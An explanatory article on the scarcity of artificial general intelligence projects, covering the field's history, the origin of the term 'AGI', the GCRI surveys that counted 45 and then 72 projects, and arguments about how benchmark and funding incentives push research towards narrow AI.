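# Why few projects set out to build artificial general intelligence, and how small independent groups have tried

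## What an AGI project is and how AI research came to favour narrow problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones its builders did not prepare it for. The founders of AI research set out in the 1950s to build something close to it. By the 1980s most of the field was working on separate, well-defined problems, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. For decades afterwards, only a small minority of projects said they were building general intelligence. Researchers still disagree about how small that minority was and why it stayed so small.

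### The Dartmouth aim and the turn to narrow problems

In August 1955 four researchers proposed working together for a summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded the statistical theory of information. McCarthy later told a symposium of the AAAI, an American society for AI research, that they had written the proposal for the Rockefeller Foundation and that the term "artificial intelligence" comes from it.

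In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs, though slow computers with little memory might also get in the way.

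McCarthy and his three co-proposers promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems, although Peter Voss, who runs the AGI company Aigo.ai, and Mlađan Jovanović write in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that McCarthy expected thinking machines within a few months. The four proposers divided the subject into seven parts, including language, networks of artificial neurons, how to measure the amount of calculation a problem needs, and the role of randomness in creative thought. AI researchers therefore divided the work from the beginning, but most later stopped planning to put the parts back together.

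Some early projects did try to build general intelligence, and they fell well short. Wang and Goertzel argue in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, that these disappointments made mainstream researchers wary of very ambitious work and led them to focus on single domains and single mental functions. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s in an online introduction to the field (Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*).

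Researchers disagree about whether the move to narrow problems was good. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook has introduced generations of students to AI, welcomed a field in which people extended existing theories, backed their claims with theorems or experiments, and worked on real applications instead of toy problems. Wang and Goertzel grant that applied AI achieved a good deal, but they object that the field has split into parts that nobody knows how to combine into one general system.

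The disagreement is about whether solved subproblems are parts of a solution to the larger problem. Pennachin and Goertzel argue in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that they mostly are not, because the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind. In their view, a researcher can therefore succeed at the first and learn little about the second. All of these critics were building AGI systems of their own, which is a reason for some caution about their argument.

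### What "general" adds

Narrow AI does one task or one family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers programmed it with the rules of chess and a way to score positions, and built hardware that could search enormous numbers of possible move sequences. All of this was specific to chess. Voss pointed out on InTechnology, an Intel podcast, that the machine could not even play checkers, and that the ingenuity in its chess came from the engineers.

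If someone instead gave the machine the written rules of a board game that nobody had ever played and asked it to play well by the next day, the engineers could not supply a scoring method, because they would not have seen the game either. The machine would have to take over work that the engineers did for Deep Blue. It would have to work out from the rules which moves are legal, learn by playing against itself which positions tend to lead to a win, and preferably reuse something it learned from earlier games, such as when giving up a piece is worthwhile.

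MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, goes part of the way towards generality. It mastered games from chess to Go by trial and error, but DeepMind trained it afresh for each one. Even a program that could learn any board game would still be narrow by most people's standards, because board games are a single family of tasks. An AGI would also have to handle other kinds of tasks that its builders hadn't prepared it for, such as reading a contract or planning an experiment.

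Researchers have not all agreed on any example of AGI, so descriptions of it use hypothetical ones. Voss describes a machine that could become a scientist, a doctor or a call-centre operator by learning the job roughly as a person would. The IEEE explainer *Artificial general intelligence* emphasises transfer, a system's ability to apply what it knows in a new setting without being retrained for the task.

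Researchers also disagree about how much the word "general" covers. Wang separates several readings:

- An AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve. Most people have this reading in mind, and it makes large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text) look like the right road.
- An AGI can solve every problem that any computer could solve. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally rational agent, meets this standard on paper, but no computer can run it.
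- An AGI can try to solve any problem that someone can express to it, with no guarantee of success. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, follows this reading.

Wang knows of no AGI researcher who has proposed that an AGI would solve all problems, though critics sometimes attack that reading. The choice among the other readings affects how researchers evaluate a system. Someone who holds the first will test it on what people can do today, while someone who holds the third will care much more about how it handles unfamiliar problems.

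Arguments about AGI often refer to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One well-known benchmark, ImageNet, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program's score depends on how often it correctly names the main object in a photograph.

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind. It specifies the mind's memory, learning, reasoning and action, and how they work together. For example, ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thought, keeps facts in one memory and if-then rules in another. At each step, the program compares its rules with the contents of a few small buffers, which hold whatever it is attending to. If several rules fit, it uses an equation to estimate the net benefit of each and carries out the best one. Other equations determine whether it can recall a fact, and how quickly,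 based on the context and how it has used that fact before. To model how people solve a puzzle, a researcher adds the knowledge for that puzzle and compares the program's results with those of human volunteers.

### How the field got its name

The term "AGI" came out of a search for a book title. In about 2001 Ben Goertzel, who had run an AI company called Webmind in New York, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin began collecting papers from people who still wanted to build thinking machines. The group included Wang and Shane Legg, who had both worked at Webmind, and Voss, an electronics engineer who had built a 400-person software company and then spent five years studying intelligence. Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

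The editors' provisional title was "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and he credits Legg with suggesting "artificial general intelligence". He was less definite in an interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, where he said that either Legg or Voss proposed it on an email list and that each may believe he invented it. Voss told InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together in 2002. DeepMind credited Legg with coining the phrase when it introduced the podcast episode *The road to AGI* (2022). Wang had wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but was overruled. These accounts are broadly consistent if Legg or Voss suggested the term and the group adopted it, but the surviving recollections do not support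 a more exact account.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" before any of them, in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Goertzel learned of this earlier use only some years after choosing the title.

The obvious alternative to "artificial general intelligence" was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting name for a machine that plays chess as well as Deep Blue. They also objected that philosophers, following John Searle, already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. "General intelligence" was familiar from psychology, where the "g factor" is the common ability that IQ tests are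 supposed to measure. Goertzel never fully loved the term "artificial general intelligence" but came to like it well enough, though he pointed out that no real system will ever be completely general.

Sources differ on whether the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in 2005, 2006 or 2007. A community formed around it fairly quickly. Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006 that drew about 40 researchers. The institute said AI was "poised to make a transition" from specialised problem-solvers to human-level and general intelligence, in a statement quoted in KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006).

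Most mainstream AI researchers did not share that view, so, according to Wang, the AGI researchers organised their own conferences from 2008, started a journal in 2009 and set up a society. The programme of the first conference, *AGI-08 Conference*, was varied. John Laird spoke about extending Soar, a long-running cognitive architecture, Sergey Pankov about a computable approximation to AIXI, Hugo de Garis and colleagues about evolving an artificial brain in China, and Goertzel's team about teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life. There was also a panel on "the Coming AGI Renaissance".

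The conference has met every year since. The *Events* page of the AGI Society, a nonprofit, lists the nineteenth for San Francisco in July 2026, and the organisers of the AGI Conference say more than 500 people attend each year, including those who take part online. The society also publishes an open-access journal twice a year. One issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) consisted of a single article with 25 authors. They included Legg and Wang, as well as Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Tomáš Mikolov, whose word vectors had become a standard tool in language processing. This community was never fully separate from mainstream AI research, and by 2020 prominent mainstream researchers were publishing in its journal.

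### Three ways to define an AGI project

Counting AGI projects requires deciding what qualifies as one. The simplest test is whether a group's members say they are building AGI. OpenAI passes, since the company has described building AGI as its founding goal, as Science Friday reported. The test is easy to apply, but any group can pass it just by making the claim. It can also miss people who pursue general intelligence but prefer not to use the term "AGI".

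Voss and Jovanović apply a stricter test, asking whether a piece of work is a clearly identified step in a detailed overall plan for reaching AGI. They find that very little AI research qualifies and that research on generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, does not, so OpenAI fails this test. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a plan. OpenAI presented its model GPT-4 as a milestone in an effort to scale up deep learning, and someone who thinks that bigger networks lead to general intelligence will see that effort as a fairly direct plan for AGI.

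The remaining option is to judge a project by what its system can do, whatever its makers intended. For most of the history of AI, no project met this standard. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the projects in their own book had been "terribly successful yet" as AGI. More recently, some eminent computer scientists have argued that large language models already are AGI, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. Wang regards such announcements as personal opinions, because researchers have no agreed measure of general intelligence and because a demonstration usually shows that a system can do something once, not that it can do it in most cases.

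Experts disagree about which projects count as AGI projects. Cyc, begun in the mid-1980s, is an attempt to encode human common sense by hand in formal logic. Wang includes it in his list of representative AGI projects, which must be clearly oriented towards AGI, still active and well documented in technical publications. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that Cyc had soon drifted away from AGI, because its staff had no systematic programme for turning the stored knowledge into an autonomous mind. Even a careful count, such as the one in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), therefore depends on how it defines an AGI project.

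A workable compromise is to call a group an AGI project if it says it is building AGI and shows some work towards it. Far fewer groups have been pure AGI projects, whose day-to-day work follows a plan for general intelligence and is not directed by a narrower product or benchmark.

There are four common explanations for the scarcity of AGI projects. The first is that funders, universities and companies reward quick, easily measured results, and narrow work produces more of them. The second is that after the early failures, researchers came to see attempting general intelligence as something like building a perpetual motion machine, and avoided it to protect their reputations. The third is that general intelligence was too vague or too distant a goal for anyone to make progress by aiming at it directly. The fourth is that the scarcity is partly a result of how AGI projects are defined, and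 a different definition would include many more of them.

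## How many AGI projects have been counted

Before 2017, the main evidence that AGI projects were rare came from lists of well-known examples. Several technical surveys had compared selected designs, but none was meant to cover every project. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, made the first attempt at a full count. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), by its executive director, Seth Baum, identified 45 active projects. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the count for GCRI with a wider search and found 72.

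Most of this apparent 60 percent growth in three years came from a wider search. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the same search to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then.

### How the surveys worked

Baum relied mainly on academic sources. According to GCRI, he went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar and drew on what he already knew. This was a good way to find professors who published, but it was much more likely to miss a three-person company that didn't.

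For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues updated these sources and added three more: Crunchbase, a database of companies that includes many start-ups; GitHub, a website where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They did most of this work between June and September 2020. Both surveys used only public information, and the 2020 search was mainly in English, so the totals are lower bounds.

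A project counted as active in 2020 if it produced a visible update between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update did not have to show technical progress, because a project might be doing its research in private. For 2017, the equivalent period was 2015 to 2017. Under this rule, a project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. The 72 projects counted for 2020 were therefore active at some point between 2018 and 2020, and the number running on any particular day was probably lower.

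Fitzgerald and colleagues classified the projects by hand. They read what each one had published, decided whether it was AGI research, and categorized it by institution type, size, goals and other traits. They acknowledge that other people could read the same material differently, and they quote Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set". They also changed 46 of Baum's entries, 22 because the projects had changed, 18 because of new classification rules, and 6 to correct mistakes or oversights.

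To be listed, a project had to either say it was building AGI or be working on something that Fitzgerald and colleagues considered AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The researchers also treated a computer simulation of a brain as a kind of AGI, so the list includes Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two large academic projects led from Lausanne, Switzerland. A count of only the groups that described their work as building AGI would be lower than 72.

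### Why the total rose from 45 to 72

Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 33 had been in Baum's survey and 39 were new to the list. But 24 of those 39 were already active in 2017, and Baum had missed them. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found one project, BasicAI, that was active in 2017 but had since stopped. Adding these 25 to Baum's 45 gives the revised 2017 total of 70. Over the next three years, 13 of the 70 became inactive and 15 new projects appeared.

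The new search methods accounted for 26 of the 39 newly listed projects: 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. With Baum's methods alone, Fitzgerald and colleagues would have found only 13 new projects. Adding the 33 projects that remained from his list would have brought the total to 46, one more than he found in 2017.

The table gives their figures for the projects Baum originally found, for 2017 after the wider search, and for 2020. All three columns use the 2020 classification rules. A few projects belong to two types of institution.

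| | 2017, original list | 2017, after wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in a private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in a university | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Small (about 5 full-time staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium (about 5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (about 15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large (about 30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
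| Large (about 50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The wider search almost tripled the number of private companies on the 2017 list but added only one university project. It found no more large or medium-large projects and only one more medium one. Baum had evidently found nearly all the substantial projects and missed mostly very small companies and people sharing code online.

Comparing 70 projects in 2017 with 72 in 2020 slightly understates the growth. The revised 2017 total includes six projects that were not publicly visible at the time. Starting dates on their later websites, or other information, showed that they had already begun. The 2020 total leaves out projects that were still hidden, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that there may have been about six of those as well. Adding six would bring the 2020 total to 78, which is 11 percent more than in 2017.

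Even 11 percent is slow compared with the rest of the field. Element AI (2019), a Canadian software company that surveyed the AI workforce, found that the number of people publishing at top AI conferences rose by 19 percent between 2017 and 2018. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in *The state of global AI research* that global AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. The number of AGI projects barely changed during the first part of that period, so their share of the field was probably shrinking, at least when measured by projects rather than people.

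The 72 projects also represented somewhat fewer than 72 independent plans for building AGI, because some shared people, technology or a research strategy. Goertzel led both OpenCog, an open-source AGI design, and SingularityNET, an AI platform that used OpenCog's technology. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy. Patrick Hammer had worked on NARS, Wang's reasoning system, before he created his own project, ANSNA. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind.

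### How many people worked on them

The size categories allow a very rough estimate of how many people worked on AGI outside the biggest organisations. In 2020 there were 66 projects in the three smallest categories. If each had the most staff that its category allows, the total would be

30 × 5 + 23 × 15 + 13 × 30 = 885.

A low estimate of 5 people per small-medium project and 15 per medium project gives 310 people. The 30 small projects would add a few more, though some were one person's hobby and had less than one full-time worker. The 66 projects therefore had very roughly 300 to 900 people in total.

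This range is less certain than the arithmetic implies. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified projects using part-time staff, outside collaborators, funding, publications and technical accomplishments as well as staff numbers, so a well-funded project with ten employees could be in a higher category than its staff numbers suggest. When a project did not list its staff, they estimated the number from LinkedIn.

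The estimate also leaves out the six largest projects. The two medium-large ones, Microsoft Research AI and the San Francisco company Vicarious, would add perhaps 60 to 100 people. The four large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The large category has no upper limit, and the largest projects had teams of more than 100, so these four may well have employed more people than the other 68 combined.

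*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that Element AI counted 22,400 published authors in its study of 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, which is the best available figure for AI researchers as a whole. The people in the 66 smaller AGI projects would equal between 1.3 and 4 percent of that number. Some of them would not be among the 22,400, since many people in small companies never publish at a conference, and the 22,400 would include students and others who did AI research only part of the time.

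Other estimates of the AI workforce differ enormously, mostly because they count different people:

- Element AI also searched online for people who described themselves as AI specialists, and estimated that there were 36,524 of them in early 2019.
- *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a dataset of AI papers that had nearly 54,000 authors in 2019.
- The Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners, at a time when Element AI's figure was about 22,000, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*.
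- By 2020 Element AI was tracking 477,956 people in the AI industry, but only one percent of them worked in research, as reported in BetaKit's *Canada punches above its weight with AI researchers in new Element AI report* (2020).

The smaller AGI projects employed less than half a percent of the AI workforce, going by Tencent's estimate. Their staff would come to between 6 and 19 percent of the roughly 4,800 industry researchers in Element AI's 2020 figures, although many people in AGI projects were not industry researchers. The conference figure is a better comparison than either, because it covers people who were doing research and includes universities. It suggests that people in small AGI projects made up at most a few percent of the research community.

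### Where the projects were and why some ended

By 2020, 39 of the projects, more than half, were at least partly in private companies. Fifteen were in universities, six in publicly traded companies, six in nonprofits and three in government bodies, and seven had no institution behind them. Four projects are counted in two of these categories. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project to build AGI. Nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research from agencies such as DARPA, part of the US Department of Defense.

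Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 were based in companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that others presumably wanted to make money too, and several openly planned to sell AGI as a product. Three companies explicitly rejected profit as a goal.

University projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, even though interest in AI was growing quickly. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the departure of project leaders. Itamar Arel, who led a project called DeSTIN at the University of Tennessee, went to work for technology companies. Joscha Bach, who led MicroPsi, joined the AI Foundation. Claes Strannegård's project Alice in Wonderland became inactive, but he moved to another AGI project, Animats, so in that case AGI research as a whole did not lose him. Several of the remaining university leaders were nearing retirement, and Fitzgerald and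 colleagues expected that their departure could reduce the number further. (Small AGI projects often depend heavily on one person, for reasons connected with how they do their research.)

The survey gives reasons for the end of only three of the 12 projects on Baum's list that had become inactive by 2020. Microsoft bought and dissolved Maluuba, a Montréal company. SNePS, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, stopped when its leaders retired, and a project at Singapore's national defence laboratory stopped when its leader left. For the other nine, Fitzgerald and colleagues reported little more than that they saw no sign of activity. None of the stated reasons is a lack of money, but some of the nine may have run out of money, since that would also make a project look inactive from the outside.

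Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded 40 inactive AGI projects, most of them academic. This count includes the 12 from Baum's list. AGINAO lasted about two years, from 2011 to 2013, while CHREST ran for about 20 years, from 1992 to 2012.

### What the surveys left out

Besides the 72, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 projects that said they were working on AGI, or something related to it, but showed little or no evidence of it. Including them would raise the total to 111. Most were small companies that used words such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" in their Crunchbase or GitHub profiles. Some may have been doing real research in private. Others may have used the words to attract attention, for instance from search engines, which would mean that some businesses saw value in the label by 2020.

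The rule about deep learning matters much more, because deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) dominated AI research by 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded any project that did only deep learning or related work, unless it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They included DeepMind and OpenAI but left out Google Brain, another of Google's research groups. Google Brain had done some AGI work with DeepMind, but they judged that its focus was narrow AI. They also looked carefully at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found no AGI projects.

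They had practical reasons for this rule. There was too much deep-learning research to examine project by project, and including it all would have mainly shown that many people were doing deep learning. They also noted that researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

But under this rule, a group working on a cognitive architecture could qualify because of what it was trying to build, even if it never used the term "AGI", while a deep-learning group had to declare AGI as its goal. Two deep-learning laboratories could therefore train similar networks in similar ways, and only the one that declared the goal would count.

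How much this distorts the total depends on how one thinks AGI will be built. If it requires a design for a whole mind, most of the excluded deep-learning projects were too narrow to count, and 72 is a fair estimate. If larger and better-trained neural networks can become generally intelligent, much of the excluded work contributed to AGI, whether or not the researchers intended it to. The surveys cannot settle this question because the people conducting them had to take a position on it before counting. They do show that few groups outside mainstream deep learning were trying to build AGI, and that few deep-learning groups said they were.

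### Counts since 2020

Nobody appears to have published a comparable census since 2020. The closest is *AGI Research* by Ali Javaheri (2024), an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private investment. Javaheri counted 74 companies in October 2024. The total is close to 72 only by coincidence, because Javaheri was counting companies for investors. The list includes Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, and Stability AI, best known for its image generator. University projects such as ACT-R and Soar would not normally appear in a database of investment deals. Both counts include OpenAI, DeepMind and the Canadian robotics company Sanctuary AI.

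Javaheri's data show how quickly investors' interest grew. Venture capital firms made 11 deals with these companies in 2021, 41 in 2023, and 39 in the first nine months of 2024. Several of the companies, such as xAI and Sakana AI, were founded after the 2020 survey, and investors have since backed many more new laboratories.

Other lists are deliberately selective. Wang's list of representative AGI projects, updated in February 2026, has 13 entries. One of them, ChatGPT, stands for all large language models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and every other company that trains one share a single entry. Wang also counts SNePS and MicroPsi as ongoing, though Fitzgerald and colleagues had classified them as inactive in the 2020 survey.

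Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that say they intend to develop AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", so a search limited to companies that apply the term to themselves could miss one of the most important.

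Researchers have also counted papers. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) describes a search of Dimensions, a large database of publications, for papers since 2015 with terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI", "human-level AI" or "machine superintelligence" in the title or abstract. By 15 January 2025 there were 2,545 such papers.

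The 2,545 papers that mention AGI or a similar term are a tiny share of AI research. Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 English-language AI articles between 2019 and 2024, which ETO gives as 25 percent of the world total, and this implies about 1.8 million articles worldwide. The AGI papers would be about 0.14 percent of these, even though they cover four more years. A broader count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) gives about 496,000 AI publications in 2021 alone. The databases differ in what they include, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

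The count of 2,545 papers also doesn't measure how much research aimed to build AGI. The study then selected 191 of the papers for their relevance to the United Nations' development goals, and many of these covered legal, medical or educational topics, such as criminal responsibility and tutoring systems. A legal scholar's article on whether a machine could commit a crime would be counted if its abstract mentioned "strong AI", while a technical paper on improving Soar would be missed if it described Soar only as a cognitive architecture.

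## The view that funding and careers reward narrow results

Voss and Jovanović blame incentives for much of the scarcity of AGI projects. They argue that the people who employ, fund and judge researchers usually want something other than progress towards AGI. Academics have to publish, and companies have to impress investors, for instance by beating humans at a game. Most researchers try to beat the existing benchmarks and have little reason to replace them. On their account, a professor or an investor can think AGI a wonderful goal and still sensibly spend this year on something narrower.

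### External and internal intelligence

When a computer solves a problem, the intelligence behind the solution may belong mostly to its programmers, as it did with Deep Blue. Voss and Jovanović call this external intelligence. A system with internal intelligence can acquire knowledge and skills and adapt when its circumstances or goals change. In their view, AI researchers gradually shifted from asking how to build a system that has intelligence to asking how to use their own intelligence to reach a particular goal.

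Voss does not think machine learning changed this much. In *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science, he points out that people still select and label the data, choose the system's design and tune its settings for each application. In an interview with Earley Information Science, a consulting firm, he put OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the same category as Deep Blue because, he said, the intelligence lay with its designers and the machine itself could not reason or learn.

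This is much less convincing for GPT-3 than for Deep Blue. OpenAI's engineers wrote no procedure for translating French or summarising a letter. The network picked up both abilities while learning to predict text. Voss and Jovanović make a better objection in their paper, that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge before anyone uses it and does not keep learning as it works. The distinction between external and internal intelligence is therefore a matter of degree. A rough way to place a system is by how much work people have to do when the task changes. Engineers would have had to redo nearly all their work to make Deep Blue play checkers, while a user can switch a language model from translating to summarising with one sentence.

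### The narrow AI trap

Some projects set out to build internal intelligence but end up with the external kind. Voss and Jovanović call this the narrow AI trap. They think even a team with a good theory, enough money and the right benchmarks can fall into it, because people naturally want to show the most progress in the shortest time.

Suppose a company with ten engineers is building a program meant to learn any office job from instructions and practice. The engineers test it on answering customers' questions for an insurer and booking appointments for a hospital, with 100 test cases for each job. The program gets 40 right on each. In three months the company has to demonstrate the program to an investor who is interested in insurance and wants to see a score of 80.

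The engineers estimate that three months of work on the learning method would raise both scores by 5 points. If they spend the time writing answers to the most common insurance questions by hand, they can raise the insurance score to 85. They write the answers, and the investor is impressed and pays for another year of work on insurance. The company hires more people to write more answers. By the end of that year, the program scores 95 on insurance but still scores 40 on the hospital job because nobody has worked on the learning method.

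The table compares this with what would have happened if the engineers had kept improving the learning method by 5 points every three months.

| | Insurance | Hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Handwritten answers, after 3 months | 85 | 40 | 62.5 |
| Handwritten answers, after 15 months | 95 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Better learning, after 3 months | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Better learning, after 15 months | 65 | 65 | 65 |

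Even after 15 months, someone who looked only at the average would prefer the handwritten answers. Better learning would be an advantage on a third job that nobody had prepared for, where the program might score about 65 instead of 40. But the company would probably not have lasted that long, because its program would have scored 45 at the demonstration.

Voss and Jovanović say that avoiding the trap takes careful discipline. Voss has first-hand experience of the problem, because his own companies have relied on selling narrower products. The example also favours their argument by assuming that the engineers know how to improve the learning method at a steady rate. If they don't, the company loses very little by writing the answers.

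### Where the pressure comes from

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, found that a state-of-the-art result, meaning the best score so far on a benchmark, gradually became necessary for acceptance at the major machine-learning venues, though it was not always enough. They argue that the safest career choice is to make a small change to the method that currently scores best. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats their argument. A more recent paper, *Position* (2026), criticises the field for judging work either by benchmark numbers or by mathematical guarantees that hold in idealised settings. A half-finished general system would usually have neither. The link to promotion is plausible but less well supported, since Koch and Peterson interviewed researchers and counted papers but did not track who got jobs.

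Grants were once longer and broader. In the early 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who ran computing research at DARPA, wanted to "fund people, not projects". The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for about three decades it made grants of two to three million dollars a year to leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. This changed after AI researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed that teams compete on a single task, such as transcribing speech, using recordings they had not seen before. The team with the highest accuracy would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". Such competitions would have made it hard for a scientist to fund a ten-year plan for a thinking machine.

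Investors also want results by a certain date. In August 2018 GoodAI, an AGI company in Prague, organised a conference that included a panel on investing in general AI. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports that the panellists agreed venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years. They thought AGI was too far away for that and that governments should pay for it. Some suggested that governments give the money to private managers such as themselves, so they had some financial interest in the advice.

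One panellist, Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe, also said that investors are like sheep and wait for someone else to make the first big move. Later investment fits that remark. Quartz, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reported that US private investment in AI has since reached $285.9 billion a year, and some of the money has gone to companies that say they are building AGI. For this to happen, investors only had to start believing that the returns would come sooner, without becoming any more patient.

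Customers usually want one task done well, and Voss admits that a narrow system is normally the fastest and cheapest way to do it. The designers can use any trick, build in whatever the program lacks, and ignore every case outside the specification. He writes that a machine built only for Go will beat an equally powerful AGI at Go, so the AGI will keep losing as long as people only ask for things like Go. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds that a company can write a list of tests for a program that does three things, but it is unclear how it would test a program that is supposed to do anything. The post also gives a reason companies might want to build AGI. The best search engine may earn a hundred times as much as the second best, so a small improvement from a much more sophisticated system can be worth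 a lot of money.

Finally, Voss and Jovanović expect the first systems on a real path to AGI to do very poorly on existing benchmarks, IQ tests and professional exams. They may be right, but a system that is making no progress toward AGI would also score badly, and a funder who sees only the scores can't tell the two apart. AGI researchers therefore need some other way to show progress, such as results on tasks that they did not prepare for.

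### How benchmarks took over AI research

Koch and Peterson were not promoting an AGI design, so their history is a useful check on Voss and Jovanović. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

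In their account, DARPA's contests worked almost immediately. The first, in 1987, compared a Carnegie Mellon speech system that used handwritten rules with one from the company BBN that used statistics learned from recordings. The statistical system won narrowly, then won easily the next year, when five more teams competed. Linguists had dismissed statistical methods as "dumb engineering", and decades of argument had not settled the matter. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA with making such contests the norm and helping to move AI from symbolic methods to machine learning.

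For about 20 years, several kinds of machine learning competed on fairly equal terms. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. Research on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013. Publication on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank.

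Koch and Peterson think benchmarks were only part of the cause. Neural networks could make much better use of graphics chips and huge datasets than other methods could, and companies such as Google and Facebook had both. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest option because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes how the reliance on benchmarks and the growth of neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks measured accuracy, where large neural networks were strongest. Because nobody could easily explain how the networks worked, researchers came to depend even more on benchmarks to judge them.

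This supports the claim that scoring discourages alternatives, but in the same events an unpopular idea won because of a score. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might never have accepted it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks and still calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". A benchmark evidently hinders a new method seriously while the method scores worse than its rivals and helps it greatly once it scores better, so much depends on whether an AGI project can survive until then.

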